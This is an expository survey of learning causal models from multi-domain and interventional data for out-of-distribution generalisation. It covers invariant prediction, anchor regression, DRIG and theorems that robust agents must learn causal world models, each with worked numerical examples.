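# Learning causal models from multi-domain and interventional data for out-of-distribution generalisation

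## Distribution shift, causal models and interventions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict or act well in a setting whose data differ from its training data. Ordinary training often fails to produce this ability. A vision system that recognises an object accurately can fail badly when the object appears in an unusual place, and a medical classifier can lose accuracy in clinics unlike those that supplied its training data. One proposed remedy is to build models that capture which quantities influence which others, and by what process. Its proponents expect these causal processes to stay the same when much else about the data changes.

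Learning causal structure usually takes more than a large dataset from one source. Researchers combine data from several environments, which many papers call domains, or they intervene by deliberately changing part of the system and recording what happens. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a country or an experimental condition, with its own probability distribution. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that data augmentation, pre-training and better architectures have improved robustness, but argue that these may not be enough without a causal model of how the data arise. Researchers dispute both this claim and whether such a model can be learned from the available data.

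### What ordinary training assumes

Most machine learning assumes that data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): every example, including those the model meets after training, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and targets Y. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, spell out what follows. Let L(f(x), y) be the loss when a predictor f meets input x and the true target is y. The true risk of f is its expected loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute because nobody knows the distribution. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n training examples:

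R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way of training, picks the f with the lowest empirical risk. With i.i.d. data, this average approaches the true risk as n grows, so a predictor that does well on enough training examples should do about as well on new ones. Schölkopf and colleagues note that under this condition some methods, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks, provably converge to the lowest achievable risk. They add that benchmark designers can ensure the data are i.i.d. by how they build the training and test sets. A high benchmark score is then mainly evidence of performance under that condition.

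When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, the average loss minimised in training no longer estimates the test loss. How much this harms performance depends on what changed. Tamang and colleagues separate covariate shift, where P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not, from semantic shift, where P(Y | X) itself changes. They expect ERM to perform poorly under both, which is too strong for covariate shift. If the training data cover every input that will occur later and the model is flexible enough, ERM with plenty of data learns the right function for all of them.

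ERM learns the average of Y given X on the training inputs. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that there is no prior reason to expect the result to be correct on other inputs. No set of training photographs covers every case. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a training set of dogs in front of grass, followed by a test image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A classifier that relied on the grass will fail to recognise this dog. The link between grass and dogs is a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction in the training environments but changes or reverses in others.

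### With and without data from the target environment

In domain adaptation, the learner gets some data from the new environment, whereas in domain generalisation it gets none. For example, deploying a diagnostic model at a new hospital is an adaptation problem if the hospital provides a batch of its scans beforehand, and a generalisation problem if the model must work on the first patient without them. Usage varies slightly. Tamang and colleagues reserve "adaptation" for cases where the target data has no labels, while Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use it for cases with any new data from the target.

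The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) starts from a set E_all of possible environments and a smaller set E_train inside it that supplies the data. The goal is the predictor with the best worst case:

minimise over f the maximum, over e in E_all, of E[L(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

The maximum is taken over all environments, including those that supply no data. Other definitions are less strict. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), the predictor has to do well on only one unseen target environment, and the training environments share a single set of labels.

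If E_all may contain any distribution, the worst-case problem is hopeless, because E_all then contains a distribution in which the labels are the reverse of what f predicts. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) start from the same impossibility in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. Collecting more environments does not help by itself, since their distributions need not be related in any meaningful way, as Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*. We therefore need an assumption about how the environments are related, and the causal proposal is that they share most of their mechanisms.

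### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation per variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ is the set of causal parents (direct causes) of Xᵢ, and the Uᵢ are noise terms that are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must not contain cycles. The sign := marks an assignment, not an equation that can be solved in either direction. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of weather stations, with altitude A and average annual temperature T. Altitude affects temperature, so T := f(A, U_T), but heating a station does not change its altitude.

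Such a model implies a joint distribution that splits into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

This is the causal factorisation, and each factor is a mechanism, the process that sets one variable given its direct causes. Probability theory allows many other factorisations. For example, P(A, T) equals both P(A) P(T | A) and P(T) P(A | T), but only P(A) P(T | A) follows how the data are generated.

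Treating the noise terms as independent implicitly assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the model includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. Perry and colleagues themselves call this assumption strong.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's parents on it. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so symptoms no longer affect that decision as they did when doctors made it. A soft (or imperfect) intervention changes the mechanism but keeps some of the parents' influence. For example, a new guideline might lead doctors to prescribe a drug more often while still taking symptoms into account.

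Predicting from a variable's observed value is a different task from predicting what happens when someone sets the variable to that value. The tutorial *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) illustrates this with an espresso machine. The pressure gauge is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but pushing the needle with a finger doesn't change that pressure. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone forces X to equal x.

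### One joint distribution, several causal models

Write N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and take two models of the same pair of variables.

- Model A: X ~ N(0, 1), and Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.
- Model B: Y ~ N(0, 1), and X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36.

In Model A, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1 and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. By symmetry, Model B has the same variances and covariance. Means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two joint distributions are identical. Anyone who observes X = 2 should predict 1.6 for Y, whichever model is true.

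If an intervention sets X to 2, the equation for Y in Model A still holds, so the best prediction of Y is still 1.6. In Model B, the intervention removes the equation for X and Y still follows N(0, 1), so the best prediction is 0. Predicting 0.8X in Model B would then give an expected squared error of 3.56, compared with 1 for predicting 0.

A hidden common cause can also produce the same data. In Model C, X and Y each equal √0.8 times an unmeasured variable Z ~ N(0, 1), plus its own independent noise of variance 0.2. The variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, as before.

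| Model | Graph | Best prediction of Y after observing X = 2 | Best prediction of Y after setting X = 2 | Best prediction of X after setting Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X → Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| B | Y → X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C | X ← Z → Y | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

No i.i.d. sample of X and Y, however large, can separate the three. This problem is general, and Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with storks and human birth rates, which are correlated across Europe. Without further assumptions, "storks bring babies", "babies attract storks" and "economic development affects both" can all produce exactly the same set of distributions. The normal distribution is an especially hard case. If an analyst knows that the relation is linear and the noise is not normal, the direction can be inferred from the data. Perry and colleagues review methods of this kind and note that the assumed form may be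 wrong.

Identifiability fails here. A model is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) define this precisely as the condition that no two parameter settings produce the same distribution. Full identifiability often cannot be achieved, so theorems usually establish it only up to a stated ambiguity, such as the order or scale of the variables. In the example, one experiment that sets X distinguishes A from B, but distinguishing B from C requires an experiment on Y.

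### What observational data can reveal

With three or more variables, i.i.d. data can reveal more about the causal graph, because different graphs can imply different conditional independences. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the two ends are dependent but become independent given X₂. The reversed chain and the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ imply the same. In the collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃, the ends are independent but become dependent given X₂. With enough i.i.d. data, an analyst can therefore identify the collider but cannot distinguish between the other three graphs.

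Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. They share the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents have no direct link. Observational data alone can generally narrow the graph down only to this class. Sometimes the class is small, but when every variable is connected to every other, none of the arrows' directions can be determined.

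Inferring causal structure from independence tests also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. Suppose X raises Y by one unit directly and lowers it by one unit through Z. The effects cancel, so X and Y appear unrelated and a method based on independence tests will infer the wrong graph. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that such cancellation has probability zero when the strengths of the paths are random. But some systems are designed to produce it. A good thermostat, for example, makes the outdoor temperature's direct effect on a room cancel against its effect through the heating. Finite data add another difficulty. Schölkopf and colleagues describe testing for conditional independence as notoriously hard when there are many continuous variables to condition on.

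### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Two assumptions connect distribution shift to causality. The first is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As Schölkopf and colleagues state it, changing one of a system's mechanisms does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves can still be strongly dependent.

Two datasets of altitude A and temperature T, one from weather stations in Austria and the other from stations in Switzerland, will have different distributions of altitude P(A). But P(T | A) should be nearly the same in both, because the physics that makes high places colder is the same. P(A | T) doesn't have this stability, because it depends on both the physics and P(A). This is why there is hope that predicting a variable from its causes will still work under some distribution shifts.

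The second assumption, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that a small change in distribution usually comes from changes in only a few mechanisms.

Model A illustrates the two assumptions. Suppose a second environment raises the mean of X from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else. In the causal order, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, as the best prediction of Y is still 0.8x. In the reverse order, both factors change. The mean of Y goes from 0 to 0.8, and the best prediction of X from Y goes from 0.8y to 0.36 + 0.8y. Perry and colleagues prove that, for any two variables, a change in either causal mechanism changes both factors of the reverse order, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common cause that varies within an environment. The causal direction is therefore identifiable when exactly one mechanism changes between environments, with no assumption about the form of the equations.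 If both change, the comparison does not identify the direction.

A precisely tuned shift could mislead this test. In Model A, moving the mean of Y to 1 while leaving P(X | Y) unchanged would require moving the mean of X to 0.8 and adding exactly 0.36 to the equation for Y. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) treats this sort of contrived tuning as the reason to regard P(X) and P(Y | X) as independent mechanisms.

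How sparse a shift must be varies from one theorem to the next. Perry and colleagues require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. For their main results, von Kügelgen and colleagues allow only one mechanism to change per environment. That condition is plausible in a laboratory where an experimenter targets one gene at a time, but much less so for countries, which differ in nearly everything. Garg and colleagues concede that soft interventions on several variables at once are the norm in practice. Whether a shift is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. Moving a camera changes almost every pixel in an image but only one fact about the scene, so one branch of the field looks for latent variables behind the pixels.

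Sparsity, the assumption that a shift changes only a few mechanisms, matters more than it may seem to. Without it, calling a shift an intervention rules out nothing, because, as Richens and Everitt point out, mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over a fixed set of variables.

### Shifts that fit badly

Under selection bias, a single change in how records are selected can look like a change in every mechanism upstream of the selection. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, work through a case in which W causes X, X causes S, and a record enters the data only if S exceeds a threshold. For example, W could be a patient's age, X the severity of an illness and S a referral score. If a hospital raises its threshold for admission, the distribution of age and the distribution of severity given age both shift among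 admitted patients, even though nothing about the illness has changed.

A hidden common cause distorts the data differently from selection. Suppose X = αZ + γW + noise, where Z is unmeasured and its mean rises from 0 to δ in a second environment. The expected value of X at W = w then moves from γw to αδ + γw, while the distribution of W stays the same. Nanavati and colleagues show that, except at exceptional parameter values, a changing hidden cause shifts only the mechanisms of its children, whereas a changing selection rule shifts the mechanisms of all the selection variable's ancestors. They build a test on this difference. The theorem covers only one hidden variable changing at a time, and the test needs a causal graph as input, though a learned graph did about as well as the true one in their experiments.

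Some shifts change the set of labels or input variables. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may encounter a fox. Changes to the existing mechanisms cannot add this third label. In *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) study new input variables, which can arise even when the underlying distribution does not shift. Suppose one laboratory records lifestyle, blood tests and disease, while another records blood tests and genomes and wants to predict disease, which it cannot observe. The two laboratories' optimal predictors must agree on average for any given blood test result, but Guo and colleagues prove that predictors arbitrarily far from the optimal one can also meet this requirement.

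Causal assumptions recover part of the loss. If the three inputs are independent causes of the disease measure and the noise is additive, the first laboratory's prediction errors contain the effect of the unmeasured genome. Guo and colleagues show how to infer from the moments of those errors how strongly the outcome responds to the missing variable, and use this to build a predictor for the second laboratory. They present the approach as a proof of concept, not a robust method for real data.

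## Why predictions from causes survive some shifts

The hope that predictions from causes will outlast a change of environment becomes a theorem under four premises.

1. The measured features include all the causal parents of the target Y, and no hidden variable influences both Y and those parents.
2. The mechanism of Y, P(Y | its causal parents), is the same in the test environment as in training.
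3. The shift is an intervention on variables other than Y, and it may reach any of them.
4. The intervention may be arbitrarily large.

The causal predictor outputs the expected value of Y given its causal parents and ignores every other feature. Under the four premises it is minimax optimal, meaning that no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error:

f_causal = arg min over f of sup over Q in 𝒬_do of E_Q[L(f(X), Y)]

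Here 𝒬_do contains every distribution that results from setting the features to fixed values, however extreme, and "sup" denotes the worst case over that set. The result comes from Meinshausen (2018), *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*. Nastl and Hardt (2024) restate it with its assumptions in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that predicting from an invariant set of features minimises the worst-case squared error across all environments that share the invariance. A set S is invariant if P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment, and the causal parents of Y form such a set as long as nobody intervenes on Y. For the parents, the proof pairs each environment with a companion in which the parents and Y keep their joint distribution but every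 other feature becomes independent noise. Only the parents help to predict Y in the companion, so no predictor has a lower error there than the causal one, whose error is the same in both environments. Any other predictor therefore has at least as large an error in the companion as the causal predictor has in the original, so its worst-case error cannot be lower.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, point out that the causal predictor's error stays constant if Y equals a function of its parents plus independent noise. The theorem does not guarantee constant error in general. In other systems, a shift can move the parents towards values at which Y is harder to predict. A shift can also move the parents outside the range of the training data, where the learned function may be wrong.

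### One cause, one effect and a shift of varying size

Take the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, with

Y = X₁ + N_Y, where N_Y has variance 1
X₂ = Y + N₂, where N₂ has variance s

X₁ might be a patient's exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the infection, and X₂ a laboratory measurement of that severity, with s depending on the hospital's equipment. X₂ is an anti-causal feature, meaning that it is an effect of the target.

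Suppose s = 0.25 in training. Least-squares regression on both features, which is ERM with squared error, gives the predictor 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂, with an expected squared error of 0.2. Using X₁ alone gives an error of 1, the variance of N_Y, so anyone judging by data from this environment would keep X₂.

In an environment with a different s, the regression's residual is 0.2·N_Y − 0.8·N₂, so its expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.64s. The causal predictor's error is still 1. The two errors are equal at s = 1.5, but at s = 4 the regression's error is 2.6, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. The error of any predictor that gives X₂ some weight grows without limit as s does. If s can take any value, the minimax predictor must ignore X₂.

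But the noise variance has to rise more than sixfold before ignoring X₂ gives a lower error. At s = 1, four times the training value, the regression's error is only 0.68. If new equipment instead adds a constant m to every reading and s stays at 0.25, the regression's error is 0.2 + 0.64m². This exceeds 1, the error from ignoring X₂, only when m is above about 1.12, more than twice the standard deviation of the training noise. Changes in the distribution of X₁ affect neither predictor's error, because X₁ cancels out of both.

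So an unstable feature can be worth using when shifts are mild. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) construct a similar system with a yes-or-no target in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*. The environment shifts both features, and the model with both predicts more accurately, although only P(Y | X₁) is the same in the two environments. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features predicted better than the full set only under a strong shift. On 16 real tabular tasks, they found no case where causal features did better than the full set.

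The causal predictor can also do better on average than regression on the pooled data, if the relation between the target Y and its effect X₂ is unstable enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a system in which X₂ = γY + noise and each environment draws its own γ. If γ has mean zero, any weight on X₂ adds to the expected error in a new environment, so pooled regression cannot beat the causal predictor. If γ has a nonzero mean, pooled regression can predict better unless γ varies enough between environments.

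Large shifts are most plausible when someone benefits from causing them. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features, which affect the chance of a claim, and from its colour, which is only correlated with claims. Customers who work out the pricing can pay less by choosing another colour, without becoming any safer.

### Which variables the shift can reach

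If hospitals differ only in how exposed their patients are, the mechanism of X₂ is the same in all of them. Regression on both features then has an error of 0.2 in every hospital, while the causal predictor has an error of 1.

Kühne and colleagues generalise the point for an analyst who knows the causal graph and which variables an intervention can reach. They use the stable blanket of Y, a set that contains:

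- the parents of Y;
- the children of Y, except those that an intervention can reach and those that descend from such a child;
- the other parents of the children that remain.

Predicting from the stable blanket provably never gives a higher error than predicting from the parents, in any environment that the allowed interventions can produce.

They also tried this on a physical device, a tunnel in which a light source of adjustable colour shines on several sensors. The target was a yes-or-no variable computed from one infrared sensor. An adversary chose from up to 49 interventions on two other sensors to keep the average prediction low. When the adversary had many interventions to choose from, the predictor that used every variable had the highest error. Predicting from the colour settings alone was robust, but adding two sensors that the adversary could not intervene on was equally robust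 and more accurate.

The minimax result depends on the premise that an intervention may reach any variable, as another example from Kühne and colleagues shows. Let Y be a fair coin toss. A variable V copies Y perfectly when another variable W = 0, and with a small probability of error p when W = 1. An adversary can set W in any way, even as a function of Y, but cannot interfere with the copying. Y has no parents and its stable blanket is empty, so both approaches predict 1/2 every time, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A classifier that uses V and W keeps this error to at most p(1 − p) whatever the adversary does, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1.

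### When the target's own mechanism changes

Suppose a new strain of the virus raises the severity of every infection by k at any given level of exposure. The equation for Y becomes Y = X₁ + k + N_Y, and the causal predictor's error rises to 1 + k². The regression on both features has an error of only 0.2 + 0.04k², because the laboratory measurement rises with the severity. For k = 2, the errors are 5 and 0.36. Dropping the anti-causal feature for the sake of robustness would therefore make the error much larger under this shift.

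Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that an analyst can test whether P(Y | X_S) is the same across the training environments, but not whether it will be the same in a new one. They call it a strong assumption that it will be, and doubt that any nontrivial guarantee is possible without a similar assumption.

### A hidden common cause

A missing parent of Y that is unrelated to the measured parents does limited harm. It acts as extra noise, and the causal predictor stays valid unless the missing parent's own distribution changes. A hidden variable that influences both Y and one of its parents is much worse. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use this system:

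X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

X and Y could be the activity of two genes, and H the activity of an unmeasured gene that regulates both. A, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, could indicate which experimental batch a sample came from. H and the two noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1.

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Regressing Y on X gives 5/3, because samples with high X also tend to have high H. Least squares on the causal parents therefore no longer recovers the mechanism, and the relation it recovers changes when X shifts. If an intervention replaces A with a constant t, the regression's expected squared error is about 3.22 + 0.44t², while the causal coefficient's error stays at 5 for every t. The causal coefficient is still minimax optimal against arbitrary shifts in X.

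In this example, comparing the batches gives the causal effect of X on Y. The means of X and Y both differ by 2 between the batches, so the effect is the change in Y divided by the change in X, which is 1. This works because A affects Y only through X and is unrelated to H, which makes it what econometricians call an instrumental variable.

Predictions from the correct causal coefficient still get worse if H itself shifts. If the mean of H moves by t and everything else stays as in training, the causal coefficient's error is 5 + 4t², while the regression's is about 3.67 + 1.78t², which is lower for every t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, in a similar system, the true causal effect also predicted worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift. An analyst who suspects that unmeasured causes vary between environments therefore has little reason to prefer the causal predictor.

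### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and that protecting against all of them costs too much accuracy. Their method, anchor regression, is designed for shifts of bounded size. It needs an anchor A, a variable that tracks differences within the training data, such as the batch, hospital or time period, and that no other variable in the system influences. When the anchor labels separate environments, the method chooses the coefficients b that minimise

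Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ μₑ(b)²

where wₑ is the share of the data from environment e, and μₑ(b) and σₑ²(b) are the mean and variance of the prediction errors there. At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ penalises predictors that are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches the instrumental-variable estimate.

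In the gene example, the anchor regression coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). It falls from 5/3 at γ = 1 to about 1.29 at γ = 5, and approaches the causal value of 1 as γ increases further. When X shifts by 1.8, the expected squared error is about 4.66 for least squares, 5 for the causal coefficient and 4.29 for anchor regression with γ = 5. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a lower error than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.5.

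Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, anchor regression minimises the worst-case squared error over a bounded set of shifts. These shifts run in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and the bound on their size grows with √γ. In the example, γ = 5 covers shifts in X of up to √5, or about 2.24. The guarantee holds even if the anchor affects Y or H directly, although the anchor is then not a valid instrumental variable and the analyst can't use it to infer the causal effect.

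The original method is linear, but *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) adapts it to gradient-boosted trees, which can fit nonlinear relations.

### DRIG and changes in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. Suppose two hospitals supply training data on the infection, with s = 0.25 in one and s = 1.25 in the other, and every variable has mean zero in both. The mean prediction error is then zero in both hospitals for any coefficients, so the penalty has no effect. Anchor regression therefore reduces to pooled least squares, however large γ is.

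Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) that also exploits differences in variance. Write Rₑ(b) for the expected squared error in environment e, and let environment 0 be a reference environment with the mildest perturbations. DRIG minimises

R₀(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ (Rₑ(b) − R₀(b))

At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. For γ above 1, DRIG extrapolates beyond the differences in the training data. Shen and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, it minimises the worst-case error over all test environments whose noise v satisfies

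E[vvᵀ] ≤ S₀ + γ Σₑ wₑ (Sₑ − S₀)

where Sₑ is the matrix of second moments (mean squares and mean products) of the noise in environment e, and the inequality holds in every direction. When the environments differ only by constant shifts, DRIG and anchor regression coincide.

With the two hospitals weighted equally, DRIG gives the predictor that would be best if s were 0.25 + γ/2. The table shows expected squared errors for γ = 7.5, which corresponds to s = 4.

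| Predictor | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | s = 0.25 | s = 1.5 | s = 4 | s = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first hospital only | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 16.04 |
| Pooled least squares, or anchor regression with any γ ≥ 1 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 8.35 |
| DRIG, γ = 7.5 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Causal predictor | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DRIG has a lower error than the causal predictor when s is below 9. As γ goes to infinity, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients, provided that the training interventions varied the features enough and did not target Y or the hidden variables.

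Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on single-cell data, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. They tested on environments in which experimenters had perturbed some other gene, keeping only the 50 where least squares did worst. DRIG had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression, and the benefit of raising γ levelled off at around 5. This selection biases the comparison against least squares, but it doesn't explain why DRIG beat anchor regression. In a second test, they predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from data on 784 patients at other hospitals, grouped into four US regions. DRIG did better than pooled least squares and anchor regression did not, but the test set had only 67 patients.

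### What a bounded guarantee requires

Both methods depend on the shifts between training environments being smaller versions of the shifts to come. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang observe in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that training data are rarely varied enough to determine a predictor's worst-case performance. Neither method can protect against a kind of shift that was absent from the training environments.

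Rare shifts are a problem even when they occur in training, because anchor regression averages over environments. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which nine-tenths of the data come from environments that shift one feature by 1 in either direction, and the remaining tenth from environments that shift another feature by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features. Protecting against the rare shift requires γ = 10, but this also protects against shifts of 3 in the first feature, which never occurred, and so reduces accuracy unnecessarily. Londschien replaces the average in the penalty with an average over the worst-affected fraction of environments, and tested this by predicting New York taxi fares in April 2020, early in the pandemic, from six million trips in July 2019. At a similar average error, the new method had a lower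 error in the worst tenth of pickup zones.

The user also has to choose γ, and Shen and colleagues concede that without data from the target environment, this choice rests on knowledge of the field. If a small labelled sample from the target is available, a variant of DRIG uses it to set γ and the weights on the environments. In the single-cell experiment, this variant did better than every method that used only the training environments.

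This protection may not depend on causality as much as the methods' origins suggest. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar worst-case guarantee for linear predictors without a causal model. Their guarantee covers every distribution whose second moments stay within a bound, set by the average of two training environments plus a multiple of the differences between them. The best predictor for that class again moves away from pooled least squares as the multiple grows. It approaches the causal coefficients only under further conditions, including that the expected value of Y given its causal parents is the same in both environments.

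## Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

Anchor regression and DRIG protect a predictor against bounded shifts without having to recover the true causal coefficients. Richens and Everitt study a much more demanding kind of robustness. They prove that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. The proof does not depend on the agent's design or training, so the result applies to a human doctor as well as to a neural network trained without any causal objective.

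### The three theorems

The setting is a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three types of variable:

- chance variables, which make up the environment, include every common cause and each take finitely many values;
- a decision D, which the agent chooses after observing some of the chance variables, or none;
- a utility U, which is a known function of D and some of the chance variables.

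The agent's policy gives the probability of each decision for each possible observation. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own policy. In a classification task, for example, the decision D is the predicted label and the utility U is the negative of the loss.

A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Setting a variable to a constant, adding 3 to it and swapping its 0s and 1s are all local interventions. A mixture of local interventions applies one of them at random, with fixed probabilities. Anyone can define these interventions without knowing the causal graph. Making Y depend on X, by contrast, requires knowing that Y does not already cause X, because otherwise it would create a cycle.

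The theorems make two assumptions about the decision problem. The first is that the decision does not affect any chance variable that affects utility. Richens and Everitt call such a task unmediated. The second is that no single policy is optimal for every distribution of the chance variables, since an agent with such a policy would have nothing to learn.

- **Theorem 1.** For almost all causal influence diagrams that satisfy both assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the direct and indirect causes of utility.
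- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model. Each probability P′(v | parents) in that model differs from the true one by at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph has no false arrows but may lack some that stand for weak effects.
- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, a causal model that includes every common cause determines an optimal policy for any utility function of its variables, under any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε, it still determines policies whose regret grows linearly in ε.

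The causes of utility include variables that matter only because they affect what the agent observes. Theorems 2 and 3 together show that an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret under local interventions.

### Reading a probability off a decision

The proof treats the agent as a black box. An observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables announces interventions to the agent and records its decisions.

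Let X = 1 if a patient's exposure to a virus was high, and Y = 1 if the patient is infected. The agent sees neither X nor Y and must diagnose infection (D = 1) or no infection (D = 0). Its utility is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Half of all patients have high exposure, which causes infection with probability 0.9, while low exposure causes it with probability 0.3. The two infection probabilities come from an abstract example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*. The observer knows none of these numbers, nor whether exposure causes infection or infection causes exposure.

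1. The observer announces do(X = 0). The agent chooses D = 0, because 70% of patients are now uninfected.
2. The observer picks a second intervention that reverses this decision. Setting Y = 1 does so, as the utility function alone shows.
3. The observer mixes the two, applying do(X = 0) with probability q and do(Y = 1) otherwise. A patient is then uninfected with probability 0.7q, so D = 0 is the better decision only if 0.7q exceeds 0.5.
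4. The observer varies q and finds that the decision flips at q = 5/7. At that point both decisions are equally good, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) × 5/7 = 1/2, and the unknown probability is 0.7.

In general, the decision flips at

q_crit = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₂)

where Δ₁ is the difference in expected utility between the two decisions under the first intervention, and Δ₂ is the same difference under the second. The observer can calculate Δ₂ from the utility function, so q_crit reveals Δ₁. Here Δ₁ = 0.4 and Δ₂ = −1.

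If we repeat the procedure with do(X = 1) and use do(Y = 0) as the reversing intervention, the decision flips at 5/9, so the infection probability is 0.9. Exposure therefore influences infection. If infection had caused exposure instead, setting X would have left the infection rate at its overall value of 0.6, and the decision would have flipped at 5/6 for both values of X.

The observer can now find p, the share of patients with high exposure. Mixing do(Y = 0) with no intervention gives a flip at 5/6, so the overall infection rate is 0.6. Solving 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6 gives p = 0.5. The general proof also works backwards, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

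An agent allowed a regret of up to 0.05 can switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the estimate of 0.7 becomes a range from about 0.67 to 0.74. If exposure changed the infection rate by only two percentage points, the observer could not tell this effect from the agent's mistakes and would leave the arrow out.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. With a bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure still found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret. But Richens and Everitt computed the agent's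 decisions from the true environment, so the simulation doesn't test whether training produces agents that meet the bound.

### How much robustness the theorems demand

Mixtures of interventions can produce every distribution of the chance variables, so the agent must do well under all of them, including shifts in variables it never observes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms, and no doctor could do this for every conceivable treatment.

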